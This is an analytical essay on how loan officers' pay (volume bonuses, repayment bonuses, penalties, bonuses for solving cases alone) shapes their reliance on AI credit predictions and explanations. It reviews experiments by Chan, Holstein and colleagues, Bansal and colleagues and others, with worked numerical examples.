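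The two versions also suggest different answers to a question that matters more for AI advice, which is whether volume pay leads officers to rely more on their own discretion or on the numbers. The New England officers entered each applicant's data into the bank's credit-scoring model and could adjust the resulting score if they justified the change. In the draft, Agarwal and Ben-David found that volume pay doubled the weight of the officers' own risk rating in approval decisions, even though the rating gave the bank no extra information about who would default. In the published version, they found that officers on volume pay gave more weight to hard information, the kind of data a model can use. The later analysis is probably the better guide, but a result that changes this much between versions is a poor basis for predicting how officers on volume pay would treat an AI.

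### What carries over to AI advice

The Indian officers saw no prediction at all, and the New England officers had a scoring model from the early 2000s, so neither study can show whether pay for repayment makes an officer trust modern AI advice more or less. The studies do show that pay changes which risks officers accept, and there is no obvious reason this would stop when the risk estimate comes from a better model.

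An officer's pay could therefore produce a recognizable pattern of overrides. Suppose the AI recommends rejecting applicants whose predicted default risk is above 16.7%, and the officer's bonus and penalty are both $50. If she believes every prediction, she will override all the rejections between 16.7% and 50% and follow those above 50%. An officer who distrusted the AI would override it wherever her own impression of the borrower differed enough, including on some approvals and some rejections of applicants with a very high predicted risk. A lender that kept the predictions for every application, including the rejected ones, could check which pattern its officers' decisions resemble.

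The profit gain in India may carry over less well. Some of it probably came from officers reading the files more closely, and they would have less to find if an AI had already extracted most of the useful information. Whether looking for the rest is worth the officers' time depends on how much the AI missed and how much work it takes to check its predictions.

A change in pay can also make the AI's predictions wrong. Agarwal and Ben-David report that the bank's imputed model of default lost its predictive power under volume pay, and that the default rate rose although the observable characteristics of approved loans had not changed. Suppose, for example, that 100 applicants have the same data. Salaried officers interview them and reject 20 who make a bad impression, half of whom would have defaulted. Of the 80 they approve, 8 default, so a model trained on approved loans predicts a 10% risk.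 Officers on volume pay then approve all 100, and 18 default. The model still predicts 10%, below the break-even risk of 16.7%, but the lender now loses money on the group. An officer who followed the model's predictions would be overrelying on it. The opposite error could occur at a lender that starts to judge its officers on defaults, as the one in Zhejiang did in 2024. If its officers became better at screening out bad borrowers, an AI trained on their earlier loans would overstate the risk of the borrowers they still approved.

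## What people paid on repayment chose to learn from the AI

A loan officer's pay can affect what she learns about a borrower as well as how much risk she accepts. In Chan's experiment, people paid on repayment asked for the AI's risk prediction more often than people on fixed pay did, but they also more often declined an explanation of which borrower attributes drove it. Lending software can show a loan officer the prediction straight away and the explanation only if she clicks for it. If her bonus depends on repayment, the prediction is worth money to her, but she may prefer not to see the explanation.

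The abstract of Chan's working paper gives these results without figures. The numbers in this section come from published summaries of different drafts: Altiorem's summary of Chan, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, and Rand's *Harvard Business Review* article *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (2026).

### The task

In Chan's study, 2,512 online participants reviewed pairs of loan requests from unemployed people who needed money for living expenses. They saw each borrower's income, race, gender and family size. In every pair, the AI put one borrower's default risk below 10% and the other's above 90%. According to Rand, participants could follow the AI's recommendation on which borrower to fund, or override it and approve both.

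A participant's answers decided a real loan only if Chan drew that participant at random. Funding even one loan for every participant would have cost $25 million. The loans carried no interest, so the lender had nothing to gain from repayment, and unless it earned money in some other way, it could break even only if the default risk was zero. The recommendation that Chan calls profit-maximizing was therefore probably the one that lost the least money.

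Chan set out the design in advance in a public registry entry, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025). It varied five things:

| What varied | Versions |
|---|---|
| Pay | A fixed bonus of $0.50, or a $1.00 bonus that depended on repayment |
| Borrower details | Borrowers who differed in race and gender, or in having an odd or even phone number |
| Access to the prediction | Shown automatically, or shown on request |
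| Access to the explanation | Always shown; never shown; optional with no hint about its content; optional with a hint that the AI might use financial factors; optional with a hint that it might use demographics |
| Content of the explanation | A vague description of how the AI works; the same plus the effect of financial factors; the same plus the effects of financial factors, race and gender |

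Chan planned to put half the participants on each kind of pay, and to let only a quarter of them choose whether to see the prediction. If Chan kept to that plan, the figures on demand for predictions come from roughly 600 people.

The more detailed explanations used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the attributes used to make it. Suppose a model gives the average applicant a 20% default risk. Adding one applicant's income raises the figure to 50%, adding only her gender raises it to 30%, and adding both raises it to 70%. Gender adds 10 points if it is added first and 20 if it is added after income, so SHAP assigns it the average, 15 points. Income likewise gets 35, and together they account for the whole rise from 20% to 70%. A participant who saw this breakdown would learn that the applicant's gender raised her predicted risk, but not whether the prediction was accurate.

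### One loan or two?

The published accounts differ on the decision participants faced. Rand describes two loans and says participants could approve one or both. The Harvard Business School AI Institute describes a single $10,000 loan that participants divided between two borrowers.

Both versions of the task appear in the registry's history. In Chan's first entry, published in March 2025, participants were to divide one loan, giving either 90% to the low-risk borrower and 10% to the other, or half to each. Chan kept that task in the April 2025 entry but changed it to two loans on September 1, three days before the planned start. The institute's summary describes a draft from December 2025 but matches the spring plan. Altiorem's summary mentions "an equal allocation of loans", which could mean either version. Participants most likely faced the two-loan task, since it was the last one registered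 before the experiment began and Rand's later article is consistent with it.

Overriding the AI by splitting one loan equally takes $4,000 from the low-risk borrower, who would otherwise get $9,000. Approving both loans instead takes nothing from that borrower, and only the lender bears the cost. People who want to be fair to both borrowers should therefore find it easier to override the AI when they can approve both loans.

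### More predictions, fewer explanations

About 80% of participants who had the choice looked at the predictions, and about 45% looked at the explanations. The order of the choices can account for this difference without a moral motive. Participants decided about the explanation after the prediction, and once someone knows that one borrower has a default risk below 10% and the other above 90%, an explanation will rarely change their view of which loan is safer.

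The difference between the pay groups is more informative. Participants on repayment pay were more likely to ask for the prediction, although the summaries don't give the size of that increase. They were also 8.8 percentage points, or 19.5%, more likely to avoid the explanation. Together these two figures imply that about 45% of the fixed-pay group declined the explanation, compared with about 54% of the repayment group. (On average, then, about half of participants would have viewed it, slightly more than the institute's 45%. The institute may have used a different draft or a different set of arms.)

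The gap was about 10 points in a condition that highlighted the explanation's use as a fairness check. It shrank when Chan framed the explanation as purely financial, and also when phone numbers replaced race and gender. In the November 2025 abstract, reproduced in the blog post *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026), the effect "disappeared" in these cases. In the 2026 abstract, it only "faded".

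Chan interprets the pattern as willful ignorance, which means choosing not to learn something because the knowledge would make it harder to do what one wants.

### Moral wiggle room

The idea comes from an experiment in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2006). One person, the dictator, chose between two ways of paying herself and a stranger. Option A paid her $6 and the stranger $1, while option B paid them $5 each. When dictators could see all the amounts, 74% chose B, giving up $1 so that the stranger could have $4 more.

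In another version, the dictator still earned $6 from A and $5 from B, but a coin flip had decided what the stranger would get:

| | Dictator gets | Stranger gets, if their interests conflict | Stranger gets, if their interests agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| Option B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

The dictator could click a button to find out for free which column applied, but about half didn't. Among pairs whose interests conflicted, 37% of dictators chose B, half the share that did when the amounts were visible. In those pairs, every dictator who didn't click took the $6, while 75% of those who clicked chose B.

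If dictators had cared only about what the stranger received, they would have clicked to find out. Dana, Weber and Kuang conclude that many people are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. They use the term "moral wiggle room" for a situation that lets someone act selfishly without looking selfish.

People may also leave a button unclicked to avoid effort or a delay before getting paid, or because doing nothing feels more innocent than doing something. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, removed most of these reasons. Their dictators had to open one of two folders, so learning the stranger's payment and not learning it took the same effort, and the researchers couldn't tell who had chosen what. The share who chose the fair option still fell from 78% to 22% when dictators could avoid learning the stranger's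 payment. With only 27 dictators, these percentages are rough, but the drop was statistically significant.

A dictator who doesn't click in these games can hope that her choice benefits the stranger, but a participant in Chan's loan experiment already knows that following the AI means a borrower doesn't get the loan. By skipping the explanation, the participant avoids learning only whether the borrower's race or gender contributed to that outcome.

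The same logic can still apply. Suppose overriding the AI would cost her *m* in expected bonus, and following it would cause her discomfort worth *k* if she knew that it penalized the borrower's race or gender. Once she knows, she picks whichever is cheaper. If she thinks there is a chance *q* that the explanation contains such news, then reading it has an expected cost of

$$q \times \min(m, k)$$

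She skips the explanation if reading it would cost her more than satisfying her curiosity is worth. On fixed pay, *m* is zero because she can override the AI for free, so the explanation is harmless. On repayment pay, with *m* at 80 cents, *k* at 30 cents and *q* at one half, reading the explanation costs her 15 cents, so she'll skip it unless she is quite curious.

This account holds only if an override lowers the expected bonus, and the summaries don't give the bonus terms needed to check that. Suppose one borrower has a 10% risk of default and another has a 90% risk. If participants earned $1.00 only when every loan they approved was repaid, approving both borrowers instead of just the safer one would cut their expected bonus from 90 cents to about 9 cents. If they earned $1.00 for each repaid loan, with no penalty for defaults, approving both would raise it from 90 cents to $1.00, because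 another approval could only add to the bonus. That is also why such bonuses are a poor match for a lender's profit. Chan's description of a conflict between money and fairness makes sense only under terms more like the first.

### Is it really avoidance?

Two results favour willful ignorance over a general loss of interest as the reason participants paid on repayment were less interested in explanations. If they had considered the matter settled once the prediction showed which loan would earn their bonus, they should have been equally uninterested in a financial explanation. But the gap between the pay groups faded when the explanation was financial. The result from the phone-number condition also favours willful ignorance.

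The gap between the pay groups could also arise because people on fixed pay, with no money at stake, are curious about discrimination. This alternative is harder to dismiss, because the summaries report only the gap and not how often each group read each kind of explanation. If half of each group reads the explanation when they expect it to be about finances, a hint about race and gender might lower readership to 40% in the repayment group and leave it at 50% in the fixed-pay group. Or it might leave readership at 50% in the repayment group and raise it to 60% in the fixed-pay group. The gap is 10 points in both cases, but only the first involves avoidance. The separate readership rates would show which happened.

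The narrowing of the gap is also harder to establish than the gap itself. Suppose each of the five kinds of access to explanations had about 500 participants, half on each kind of pay. The gap within one of them would then have a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, and the difference between two such gaps would have a standard error of about 6.3. Even a fall from 10 points to zero would be 1.6 standard errors, which would arise by chance about one time in nine. Chan's comparisons may pool more people and be more precise, and the gap shrank under two separate changes to the design, which strengthens the case. Still, the evidence for lower demand for explanations is stronger than the evidence about the motive behind it.

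### From seeking a prediction to following it

Participants who asked for a prediction could still override it, so the results on demand for predictions don't show that paying people on repayment made them follow the AI more. Rand writes that participants paid this way chose to follow the AI's recommendations instead of checking them for bias, but none of the published accounts, including the abstract, gives a figure for how pay affected overrides. Chan planned to measure this effect. The registry lists the choice between following the AI and approving both loans as a secondary outcome, and the choices to see the prediction and the explanation as primary outcomes.

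According to the summaries, participants were 7.4 percentage points, or 40.6%, more likely to move towards treating both borrowers equally when the explanation showed that race and gender had contributed to a borrower's higher predicted risk. These figures imply that about 18% departed from the AI's recommendation without that information and about 26% with it, so roughly three quarters still followed the AI after seeing it.

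Many of the others seem to have overridden the AI even though the explanation hadn't made them doubt its accuracy. Chan paid participants to estimate the AI's future performance, and the result did not change when the analysis took those estimates into account. The estimates measure belief imperfectly, so the analysis may have missed some distrust. But many of these participants seem to have believed the borrower would probably default and objected to the grounds for refusing the loan.

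These figures allow a rough estimate of how much pay could reduce overrides by discouraging people from reading explanations. Repayment pay led 8.8% of participants to skip an explanation they would otherwise have read. If an explanation that showed a race or gender penalty would have changed 7.4% of those people's decisions, the share of overrides would fall by

$$0.088 \times 0.074 \approx 0.0065$$

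or about two thirds of a percentage point. The true effect could be larger, because people who avoid an explanation may be the ones who would feel most obliged to act on it. If all of them would have overridden the AI, the fall would be 8.8 points. Pay can also reduce overrides directly, by making it expensive to approve a borrower who will almost certainly default. With a 90% risk that seems likely to be the bigger effect, but the published figures can't confirm it.

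Skipping the explanation protected the lender's money in this task, because following the AI's recommendation lost the lender the least and people who read about the race and gender penalty departed from it more often. But this willful ignorance worked against the high-risk borrower and anyone who wanted to know whether the lender was discriminating. It could also cause the lender trouble later. Infobae's *Los empleados no están cuestionando lo suficiente los consejos de la IA* (2026), a Spanish version of Rand's article, notes that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reminded lenders in 2023 of their duty to give borrowers specific and accurate reasons for AI-assisted denials. A loan officer who never looked at the explanation would struggle to give those reasons.

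### How other people judged ignorance

Chan also asked participants to judge someone else who had made a decision described in the registry as "selfish". They could reduce that person's bonus by up to $10, paying one cent for each dollar they took away. Each participant did this for three scenarios: the decision-maker knew that the AI took race into account, didn't know, or could have found out but chose not to.

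When people paid on repayment had accepted biased recommendations, participants took away 13.3% of their earnings, according to Altiorem's summary of Chan. The penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender mattered. If that increase is relative to the 13.3%, the higher penalty is about 20%, or $2 of a $10 bonus.

Altiorem's summary doesn't make clear whether the 51% compares people who chose not to know about the bias with people who knew about it or with people who had no chance to know. Either way, choosing not to know was a poor excuse when others could see the choice. The first comparison would mean that participants considered deliberate ignorance worse than knowingly accepting a biased recommendation, while the second would mean only that they didn't treat it as an innocent mistake.

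This makes it less likely that participants skipped explanations mainly to look good to others, unless they expected nobody to notice or misjudged how others would react. *What's moral wiggle room?* (Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues, 2024) separates three reasons why people behave more selfishly when they have moral wiggle room: they expect less damage to their reputation, they believe social norms are less strict in that situation, or they expect to feel less guilty. The last reason can apply even when onlookers disapprove. If a lender records whether officers open explanations, this should discourage an officer who worries about her reputation from skipping them, but it would have less effect on one who is trying to avoid guilt.

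The size of the penalties should be read with some caution, because removing the entire $10 cost a participant only ten cents, and seeing all three scenarios invited people to treat them differently. None of the scenarios involved a person who discriminated without an AI, so the task didn't test whether following an AI reduces the blame. *A discriminating algorithm sparks less moral outrage than a human loan officer* (Dolan, 2026) suggests that it might. It reports that people feel less outrage when an AI denies loans to minority applicants than when a human does, and that they become even more forgiving after learning how the algorithm picked up its bias from historical data. A loan officer who follows a biased AI falls somewhere between those two cases.

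### Undervaluing a useful explanation

In the main experiment, an explanation could do little to help participants earn their bonus. Chan ran a second experiment in which an explanation could help and fairness played no part. The registered plan, *Value of AI Explanations* (Chan, 2025), called for 1,000 people to predict, for a possible bonus, whether a past loan applicant had repaid. The AI had labelled the applicant high risk. Participants could buy a one-line explanation naming the main feature behind the label.

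Chan used the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method to measure how much participants valued the explanation. A participant bids the most she would pay, and a computer then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than her bid, she buys at that price. Otherwise, she buys nothing. Her bid affects whether she buys but not the price she pays, so she does best by bidding what the explanation is worth to her.

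Each participant bid twice. Before the second bid, she received a private note explaining that the applicant had spent a two-year gap in employment on an accredited training programme. In the data the AI had learned from, such gaps usually meant that someone had lost a job.

The note should make the explanation more valuable. Without the note, a participant has no reason to reject the high-risk label, whichever feature the explanation shows was most important. A participant who has read the note knows that the label is unreliable if it came mainly from the employment gap but still credible if it came from something else, so the explanation can change her answer. Suppose there is an even chance that the gap was the main feature, and that the applicant's true default risk is 30% if it was and 80% if it wasn't. A participant who has only the note faces an average risk of 55%, so she predicts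 default and is right 55% of the time. If she also has the explanation, she predicts repayment when the gap was the main feature and default when it wasn't, and is right 75% of the time.

Participants' bids fell by 25.6% after they read the note, when they should have risen. Bids rose by 23.7% among people who received a short tutorial on how the note and the explanation fit together. Chan attributes the fall to a failure of contingent reasoning, meaning that people didn't work through what they would do if the explanation named the gap and if it named something else.

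The note always came before the second bid, so some of the fall could reflect fatigue or fading curiosity. That can't explain why people with the tutorial raised their bids, since they bid in the same order, but the tutorial may have hinted that the explanation was worth buying. As a check, the plan called for half of the participants to see any explanation they bought only after their prediction was final. They could bid out of curiosity but not to improve their prediction, so a similar fall in their bids would count against Chan's interpretation. The published summaries don't report the two groups separately.

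The experiment did not compare repayment pay with fixed pay, but its result is relevant to loan officers because the private note is soft information. The Zhejiang officer who learned that a client's debt had risen because of a finished home renovation was in the same position as the participants. Her knowledge is a good reason to override the AI if the rise in debt drove its prediction, but a much weaker one if something else did. Even an officer with a strong financial interest in repayment may not notice that she could use the explanation to find out what drove the prediction.

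### Would loan officers do the same?

Chan's participants weren't professionals and could earn at most a dollar from repayment. It's not obvious which way such low pay biases the result. In the simple account above, a larger bonus makes the explanation more threatening only until the money an officer expects to lose by overriding the AI outweighs her discomfort at following it. Beyond that point, she would follow the AI whatever she learned, so raising the bonus would give her no more reason to avoid the explanation. Bigger bonuses might therefore increase willful ignorance up to a limit, while making the explanation less likely to change any decision.

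Professional loan officers may also feel less personally responsible for the lender's model, or more responsible if a regulator could question them about it. Because they see hundreds of applicants, officers who read a few explanations will know roughly what the rest contain and can no longer use ignorance as an excuse in the same way. If the lender's model excludes race and gender, its explanations will be more like those in Chan's financial condition, where pay made less difference.

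Most officers also wouldn't have a free choice about what to see. In Infobae's article, Chan argues that explanations can't be left entirely to individual choice when people's incentives favour willful blindness. A lender can display explanations automatically, as Chan did in one arm of the experiment, but officers can still ignore them.

The wide gap in risk between the two borrowers is probably the biggest obstacle to applying the result to ordinary lending. One borrower's risk was below 10% and the other's was above 90%, so participants had almost nothing to gain financially from understanding the prediction. An explanation is far more useful to a loan officer whose cut-off is 16.7% when the AI predicts 18%. If she learns that a misleading item in the file raised the figure, she can approve a profitable loan she would otherwise have rejected, and a bonus for repayment rewards her for finding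 it. The same bonus could then make her want to read the explanation for its financial content and avoid it for what it might reveal about race or gender. Chan's main experiment tested the motive to avoid explanations when participants had little financial reason to read them.

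## When checking the AI is worth the effort

Catching the AI's mistakes takes a loan officer time. At the Zhejiang lender, an officer spends half an hour on each applicant and could save much of it by following the AI's recommendations. If she earns more for being right, checking may become worthwhile. Indian loan officers, who had no AI, read more of each file when a good decision earned them more. Paying officers for repayment might reduce overreliance in the same way, even if it doesn't change how much they trust the AI.

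### Accept or solve

*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) models a person as choosing between accepting the AI's answer without effort and ignoring it to solve the case herself. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) uses this model to study pay.

The person earns a reward $\gamma$ for a correct decision and pays a penalty $\beta$ for a wrong one. Solving the case costs her effort worth $\lambda$. The AI's answer is correct with probability $P_{AI}$, which she knows, and her own would be correct with probability $P_H$. On average, accepting earns her

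$$P_{AI}\gamma - (1-P_{AI})\beta$$

and solving earns her

$$P_H\gamma - (1-P_H)\beta - \lambda$$

A correct decision is worth $\gamma+\beta$ more to her than a wrong one, so solving gains her $(P_H-P_{AI})(\gamma+\beta)$ and costs her $\lambda$. She accepts the AI's answer when

$$P_{AI} \ge P_H - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma+\beta}$$

Suppose she would be right 80% of the time on her own, the effort of solving a case lowers her payoff by 0.2, and $\gamma+\beta$ is 2. She then accepts any AI answer that is at least 70% likely to be correct. If the answer is 72% likely to be correct, solving the case herself would improve her chances by 8 percentage points. That would raise her expected payoff by 0.16, which is less than the 0.2 she would lose to effort, so she follows the AI even though it is less accurate than she is. This is overreliance, although her reasoning is sound and she judges the AI's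 accuracy correctly.

If $\gamma+\beta$ rises to 20, the same 8 percentage points are worth 1.6, so she solves the case herself. She now accepts the AI's prediction only if it is at least 79% likely to be correct. Larger stakes bring this threshold closer to her own accuracy, but it stays slightly below as long as solving the case takes any effort.

Accepting the AI's recommendation at 70% or above can be a reasonable policy. Bansal and colleagues count the person's effort against the whole team's result, and if one person did all the work and bore all the gains and losses, the extra accuracy wouldn't be worth the effort. The policy becomes a problem when the decision-maker has much less at stake than her organization, as loan officers normally do.

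### What a check is worth to a loan officer

The model treats all mistakes as equally costly, but mistakes on loans are not. A more accurate calculation can use the $10,000 loan from earlier, with its gain of $1,200 if repaid and loss of $6,000 if not. Suppose the AI predicts a 20% default risk, just above the break-even risk of 16.7%. If the officer checked, she would learn that the true risk is either 5% or 35%, with equal chances. She values the effort of checking at $10.

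| Officer's pay | Her decision without checking | What checking is worth to her | Does she check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 per approval | Approve | $0 | No |
| $50 per repaid loan, no penalty | Approve | $0 | No |
| $50 for repayment, $50 penalty for default | Approve | $0 | No |
| $50 for repayment, $250 penalty for default | Reject | $17.50 | Yes |
| $5 for repayment, $25 penalty for default | Reject | $1.75 | No |

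Checking the AI is worth $420 to the lender, because half the time it turns a rejection into a loan with an expected profit of $840.

Under the first three schemes, the officer would approve the loan whatever she found, so she has no financial reason to check. The last two schemes give her the same cut-off, but only the one with the larger amounts pays enough to justify the work of checking. So a check is worth her time only if the direction of the pay lets the result change her decision and the stakes are large enough.

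As with the explanations in Chan's experiment, even a loan officer with a lot of money at stake has little reason to check the AI's prediction when the predicted risk is far from her cut-off for approving a loan.

### When larger stakes don't help

Raising the stakes can reduce overreliance only in cases where the decision-maker would be more accurate than the AI after making the effort. If the AI is more accurate on every case, then in the model she always accepts its prediction, whatever the bonus. For higher stakes to help, she also has to know how accurate she is. Suppose she believes she is right 90% of the time but is actually right 75% of the time, and the AI is right 85% of the time. With $\gamma+\beta$ at 2 and effort at 0.2, she accepts the AI's prediction if its accuracy is at least 80%, so she follows it, and her reluctance to make the effort offsets her overconfidence. With $\gamma+\beta$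 at 20, the threshold rises to 89%, so she solves the case herself and is right less often.

Simulations by Bansal and colleagues illustrate why the person's accuracy matters. They trained AIs on several datasets, including credit-risk data from the scoring company FICO, to maximize the joint payoff of person and AI instead of the AI's accuracy. They assumed that the person was always right when she solved a case herself. On the FICO data, the new training lowered the AI's accuracy from 73% to 48% but raised the expected payoff from 0.487 to 0.500, which is exactly what the person would get by solving every case alone. The payoff apparently rose because the AI was never confident enough for her to accept its answer. A loan officer who is often wrong would be worse off with such an AI.

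The model also assumes that people value money in proportion to its amount and that higher stakes don't make the work harder, for example by making them nervous. It leaves out algorithm aversion. A rational person in this model never rejects an answer that is more likely to be right than her own, so there is no underreliance for larger stakes to reduce.

### Better AI, less checking

Most loan officers check the AI's work rather than ignoring it and starting again. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people decide whether to check an AI by weighing the effort against the benefit. In their maze experiments, overreliance fell when explanations became easier to use, and also when correct answers paid more.

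Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, work out what a check is worth. It pays off only if the AI is wrong and the worker notices, and she then has to redo the task at a cost $C$ and might get it wrong herself. If she notices a proportion $\phi$ of the AI's errors, the benefit in the notation used above is

$$(1-P_{AI})\,\phi\,\big[(\gamma+\beta)P_H - C\big]$$

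If $\gamma+\beta$ is 20, $P_H$ is 0.8, $C$ is 1, and a check catches half of all errors, the check is worth 1.5 when the AI is right 80% of the time and 0.15 when it is right 98% of the time. A worker who needs a gain of at least 0.5 to justify the effort would check the first AI's work but accept the second's unread. In the formal model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a study of recruiters, checking also becomes less worthwhile as the AI improves, and a better algorithm can lower the combined performance of person and machine because the person stops paying attention.

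*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that if pay depends only on whether the final answers are correct, it would have to rise without limit to keep people checking as the AI improves. In one simple version of the model, a person chooses an effort between 0 and 1 and catches that proportion of the AI's errors. Making the effort is as bad for her as losing half the effort squared in dollars. If she earns a reward $R$ for each correct answer and the AI is wrong with probability $p$, her best effort is $Rp$. For her to catch half of the errors, the reward must be $2.50 per correct answer when the AI is wrong 20% of the time, and $250 when it is wrong 0.2% of the time.

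Lending is less exposed to this problem than the result suggests. Yin and colleagues assume that pay can't go below zero, but a lender that can collect penalties could raise the stakes without raising average pay, though limited liability restricts how far it can go. Defaults are also hard to predict, so even a very good AI leaves many applicants with a risk near the cut-off. One more fact from an interview might change the decision for these applicants, so checking doesn't lose its value as it would on a task the AI performs almost perfectly.

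In Huang and colleagues' model, a small difference in how well a worker spots errors can move her straight from doing the task herself to handing it over entirely, with no gradual reduction in checking. Two similar loan officers on the same pay might therefore use the AI in very different ways. The model also shows that stronger incentives for the worker can help the institution over one range and hurt it over another. This can happen, for example, when the institution bears part of the cost of her effort. Once she catches the errors that matter, higher pay for being right can lead her to do extra checking that costs the institution more than it saves.

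### A bonus for solving the case alone

Instead of raising all the stakes, an employer can pay for the effort directly. Holstein and colleagues add a bonus $\theta$ that the person earns only if she solves the case herself and gets it right. She then accepts the AI's answer when

$$P_{AI} \ge P_H + \frac{\theta P_H - \lambda}{\gamma+\beta}$$

If $\theta = \lambda/P_H$, the last term is zero, and she accepts exactly when the AI is at least as accurate as she is. In the first example, $P_H$ is 0.8 and $\lambda$ is 0.2, so the right bonus is 0.25. She earns it 80% of the time, so she receives 0.2 on average, which exactly offsets her effort.

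The employer has to know both numbers to set the bonus, and they differ between people and between cases. If it pays 0.5 instead of 0.25 when $\gamma+\beta$ is 2, the threshold rises to 90% and she will underrely on the AI, working alone on cases where it would have been right more often. Such errors matter less when the stakes are larger. With $\gamma+\beta$ at 20, the same overpayment moves the threshold only to 81%.

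### The experiment with distorted images

Holstein and colleagues tested the bonus on 180 people from the online platform Prolific, in three groups of 60. Each participant had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then chose whether to accept that answer or classify the photograph themselves. If they chose to classify it, a second screen showed the 16 categories without the AI's answer.

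The researchers picked the images so that the AI was right on half of them. People and the AI were about equally good on ten images, the AI was better on another ten, and people were better on the last ten. The researchers judged how hard each image was for people by how much six earlier annotators had disagreed about it.

Participants in the baseline group earned 6 pence for each correct answer, however they reached it. In the static-bonus group, a correct answer earned 3 pence, plus 3 pence if the participant had chosen to solve the image. In the dynamic-bonus group, a correct answer also earned 3 pence, but the bonus for solving the image was 6 pence if the AI's confidence was below 50% and zero otherwise. Participants in all three groups could earn at most £1.80 from correct answers.

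| | Baseline | Static bonus | Dynamic bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI, all images | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Followed the AI where people were better | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Followed the AI where the AI was better | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Accuracy, all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people were better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy where the AI was better | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
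| Images completed, out of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people follow the AI much less. Overreliance, measured in the second row, fell modestly, by 7 percentage points with the static bonus and 9 with the dynamic one. Reliance fell by far more where the AI was better, by 44 points with the static bonus and 21 with the dynamic one. If following and solving meant what they appear to mean, both bonuses increased underreliance more than they reduced overreliance.

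The first row probably exaggerates the overall fall. Holstein and colleagues weighted participants by how precisely they could estimate their behaviour, which gave more weight to people who almost always or almost never followed the AI. The differences are still large in a simple average across the three kinds of image, which gives 48% in the baseline, 21% with the static bonus and 33% with the dynamic one. Both bonus groups also earned half as much as the baseline group for a correct answer they took from the AI, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus. In the model, a lower reward for accuracy makes effort less worthwhile, so this cut alone should have led people to follow the AI more.

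The evidence for effects on accuracy is much weaker. Holstein and colleagues report that the dynamic bonus raised accuracy by 1 percentage point and the static bonus lowered it by about the same amount, both highly significant. But each difference is only about a tenth of a standard deviation. With 60 people per group, an ordinary test would give a *t*-statistic of about 0.5, and ruling out chance with reasonable confidence takes about 2. The reported values of 5 and 6 come from the weighting, which seems to treat the weights as additional observations. By the same rough calculation, the *t*-statistic would be only about 1.4 for the gain of 7 points on images where people were better. It would be about 2.4 for the fall in overreliance under the dynamic bonus, so that effect is more likely to be real.

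A lender would also care about how many cases people finished. Participants with the dynamic bonus reported a higher mental workload and completed about two fewer images than the baseline group. Multiplying accuracy by the number completed gives roughly 15 correct answers per person, compared with 16 in the baseline group. This difference is too small to support a firm conclusion, but fewer correct answers per person would be a drawback for an employer with a queue of applications.

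On the images where people were better than the AI, participants in the baseline group made more than half of their errors by choosing to solve an image and then misclassifying it. They got half of these images wrong but followed the AI on only 22% of them, so overreliance wasn't the main source of error. Most of the errors came from a lack of skill, which a bonus doesn't improve even if it persuades people to try.

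### Earning the bonus without solving anything

On images where the AI was better, people with bonuses chose to follow it less often but were more accurate. Many of them were probably using its answers anyway. A participant could look at the AI's answer, choose to solve the image herself, select the same answer on the next screen, and earn the bonus if it was right.

Participants chose to solve an image and then gave the AI's answer 45.4% of the time in the static-bonus group, 31.8% in the dynamic-bonus group and 17.3% in the baseline group, where nobody could gain from it. Some of the increase may be honest agreement, because people with bonuses chose to solve many more of the images that the AI had classified correctly. But several participants openly described doing this to get the bonus. One wrote that they would tend to solve the task for the bonus even if the AI's recommendation was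 correct.

The static bonus was also too generous. Holstein and colleagues had set it so that always solving and always following would earn the same on average, assuming that solving an image took 20 seconds. At that speed, a participant could have solved 15 images in five minutes, but the static-bonus group completed 27 on average, even though they chose to solve most of them. Under the model, a participant who expected to classify 80% of images correctly should never have accepted the AI's answer, however confident it was, unless avoiding the effort of solving an image was worth more than 1.8 pence to her.

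Paying the bonus only when a correct answer differs from the AI's would stop the copying but would reward disagreement. Suppose a participant thinks the AI's answer for an image is 60% likely to be right and an alternative is 40% likely. With a 3-pence reward for a correct answer and a 3-pence bonus for a correct override, she would earn 1.8 pence on average by agreeing and 2.4 by overriding, so she would override an answer she believed was probably correct.

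### What the bonus would do to loans

Holstein and colleagues didn't test the bonus on loans, so what follows is inferred from the earlier examples. The researchers knew what each photograph showed, so they could reward any correct answer.

A lender can reward an officer for correctly overriding the AI only when she approves an applicant whom the AI recommended rejecting, because the lender eventually sees whether the loan is repaid. If she rejects an applicant whom the AI recommended approving, the lender never finds out whether she was right.

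Such a bonus would tilt her decisions towards approving. Take the officer who earns $50 for a repaid loan and loses $250 for a default, which gives her the lender's cut-off of 16.7%. If she also earns $50 whenever she overrides a rejection and the borrower repays, that loan is worth $100 to her, and her cut-off for the AI's rejections becomes

$$\frac{100}{100+250} \approx 28.6\%$$

She now has a reason to approve applicants with a risk between 16.7% and 28.6%, on whom the lender loses money on average. If the AI predicts a 25% risk and she believes it without checking, approving earns her $12.50 on average. Like someone who copies the AI's answer, she gets paid without exercising the independent judgment the lender meant to pay for, and the lender gets extra approvals instead.

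The bonus would also reward the less valuable kind of discovery. An officer would earn it for finding a good borrower among the AI's rejections, which earns the lender $1,200, but not for spotting a future defaulter among its approvals, which saves the lender $6,000. Her ordinary pay still gives her a reason to check the approvals, because spotting a defaulter avoids a $250 penalty, but she will tend to spend her time on the rejections, where she can earn the bonus.

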